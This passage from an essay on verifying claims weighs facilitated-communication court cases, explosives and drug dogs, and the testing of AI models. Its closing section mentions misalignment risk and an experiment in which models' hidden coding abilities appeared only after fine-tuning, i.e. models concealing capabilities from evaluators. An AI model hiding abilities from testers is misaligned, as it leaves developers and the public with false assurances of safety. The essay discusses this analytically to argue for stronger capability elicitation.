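A judge sentenced Stubblefield to 12 years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2017 because the trial judge had wrongly restricted her defence, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and was sentenced to time already served. If the man did write the messages, the prosecution treated his own choice as a crime against him. If he didn't, Stubblefield had unknowingly written the replies she thought were his. A blind test with another helper, before the relationship became sexual, would have been a very small burden on them by comparison.

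If a helper is writing someone's messages, that person can't use them to complain. *Bees, Flies, and the Question of Authorship*, a critics' essay, argues that claims made on behalf of people who can't easily speak up for themselves need especially strong verification. Advocates could say that the same vulnerability makes it worse to take the board away from someone who really is spelling. Both points are reasons to check carefully who is writing.

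### The Le Pape case

Alex Le Pape, a nonspeaking student in Pennsylvania, was 16 when his family learned of Spelling to Communicate in 2017. They asked the Lower Merion School District at least 33 times over 17 months to let him use a letterboard at school and to train staff to help him, according to *Le Pape v. Lower Merion School District* (Ambro, 2024). The district watched him spell and sent staff to three days of training, but refused in November 2018. One reason for its doubts was that Le Pape's history answers came out right only after his partner had the answer key.

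Refusing to let Le Pape use the board at school may have harmed him. He had begun biting his hands and pulling people's hair, which his psychiatrist attributed to anxiety about not having the board there. The district later offered to let him bring his own board and partner, but his parents rejected the offer because they wanted the school to provide the partner.

In *J.L. v. Lower Merion School District*, the trial judge ruled for the district (Marston, 2022). In June 2024 a federal appeals court reversed her decision on the family's discrimination claims. Rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act require a public school to give "primary consideration" to the method a disabled student asks for. The school must generally honour that choice unless it can show that another effective method exists. The appeals court held that whether the letterboard worked for Le Pape was a disputed fact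 for a jury to decide.

The appeals court also said there was "ample evidence" on which a reasonable jury could side with the family. A court deciding whether a case needs a trial has to interpret the evidence in favour of the side that wants one, so this was not a finding that the method worked.

The rule about a student's choice makes sense for a deaf student who asks for a sign-language interpreter, since nobody doubts who is asking. But Le Pape testified to his preference through the letterboard, so treating that testimony as his own assumes the answer to the question the jury was supposed to decide.

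In *Spelling to Communicate Goes on Trial*, Katharine Beals, an expert for the district, describes a December 2024 hearing at which Le Pape's mother held the board while he pointed. The first message called a blind test an insulting attempt to keep him from testifying. After the judge made clear that she expected him to cooperate, another message said he agreed to the test. If his mother was choosing the letters, he had neither refused the test nor consented to it.

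His mother couldn't see the next picture, which showed a tornado approaching a house, and he spelled "Sweets with kids." After she saw it, the answer on the board was "That is before they arrive in Oz." One wrong answer in a courtroom proves little, because he may have been very nervous, but the courtroom was just as intimidating when the more fitting answer came.

The family then objected to the district's plan to use such a test at the trial, which was due to start in January 2025. No jury ever decided whether the letterboard worked for Le Pape. *FC and the Legal System*, a critics' list of cases, records a ruling for the district. In Autism Spectrum News, the family's lawyer still calls the case a landmark because the appeals court confirmed that students can take such disputes to a jury.

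### A missed bomb and a needless search

With explosives dogs, the safer choice depends on whether the dog has alerted. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb, and a dog alerts to 90% of bombs and 5% of harmless bags. Only about one alert in 5,600 will be correct. Opening every bag the dog picks out is still sensible, because a search takes a few minutes and a bomb could kill many people.

A guard who waves a bag through because the dog didn't alert is relying on the dog's ability to find explosives. If the dog can't find them, the mistake could be disastrous. So a security firm can reasonably act on alerts from a dog whose ability is in doubt, but it shouldn't assume a bag is safe because that dog didn't alert. A handler who blames a failed test on nerves may be right, but the firm should see the team pass before relying on it.

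Mistakes have different consequences when police search for drugs. Missing a small amount seldom puts anyone in immediate danger, while a dog's false alert can lead officers to search an innocent driver's car. American police generally need probable cause, or reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime, for such a search. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered when a dog's alert establishes probable cause.

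A dog called Aldo alerted at Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had been trained to detect. Aldo later alerted at the truck again, and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court said that prosecutors had to produce a range of evidence of a dog's reliability, including records of its performance in the field.

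The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It reasoned that field records miss many of a dog's failures, because officers usually don't search a car when the dog doesn't alert. The records can also make a dog look worse than it is, because an alert that seems false may be a response to well-hidden drugs or a lingering smell. The Court preferred controlled tests, in which the testers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court can presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause, but the defendant can challenge the test or argue that the handler cued the dog.

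The Court had good reason to trust controlled tests more than field records, but it did not require the tests to be double-blind. In the trials that Quigley-McBride and colleagues analysed, teams passed less often when the evaluator, like the handler, didn't know the answer. A court that relies on a single-blind certificate may therefore be crediting the dog for success that depended on the evaluator's help. A dog that alerts to a lingering smell may not have made a mistake, but a driver who had no drugs in the car is still searched.

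### Dangerous models and useful ones

Testers of AI models face a similar reversal. It is safer to assume that a model may have abilities they haven't found when judging whether it is dangerous, but that it lacks any ability it hasn't shown when judging whether people can rely on it.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why undiscovered abilities matter. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

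A judgement that relies on a model's limited capabilities is only as good as the attempts to elicit them. In the experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues, some models' hidden ability to write code appeared only after fine-tuning. If testers overlook a dangerous ability in the same way, a developer may release the model with too few safeguards. The suppression objection is therefore a good reason to try harder to elicit dangerous abilities and to leave a safety margin for any the tests missed. The judgement also needs revisiting as more capable models arrive.

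This kind of caution also has a drawback, because a developer who treated every possible undiscovered ability as real would never release anything. Testers still have to estimate how likely the model is to have an ability, based on how hard they searched for it and how close the model came to succeeding.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The model misses several in a trial, and the seller says it would have caught them with a better prompt. The hospital should ask for that prompt and test it on new cases before relying on the model. Until then, a pharmacist should keep checking the prescriptions.

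Developers may be tempted to blame poor prompts for a model's failures when they sell it, but treat similar failures as proof of inability when they assess its dangers. Either explanation could be right for a particular task, but developers should judge both by the same standard of evidence.

### Costs are not evidence

A teacher who has treated a pupil's assisted messages as his own for a year may forget that she began by assuming he wrote them. She may have been right to assume this, but the harm a mistake would do is not evidence that he wrote them. Similarly, people insure their houses because a fire would be ruinous, but buying insurance doesn't make a fire more likely.

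The judge in the Le Pape case separated these questions when she ruled on the expert witnesses. According to Beals, she would have let Le Pape's psychiatrist testify about why his health had declined, but not about whether the letterboard worked. The psychiatrist could have helped a jury understand how being refused the board had harmed Le Pape, but the jury would have needed other evidence to decide who was choosing the letters.

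Critics make the same mistake in reverse if they treat the severity of the harm to the Storch and Wendrow families as evidence that another speller isn't writing her own words. That harm is a strong reason to demand more evidence before acting on a typed accusation.
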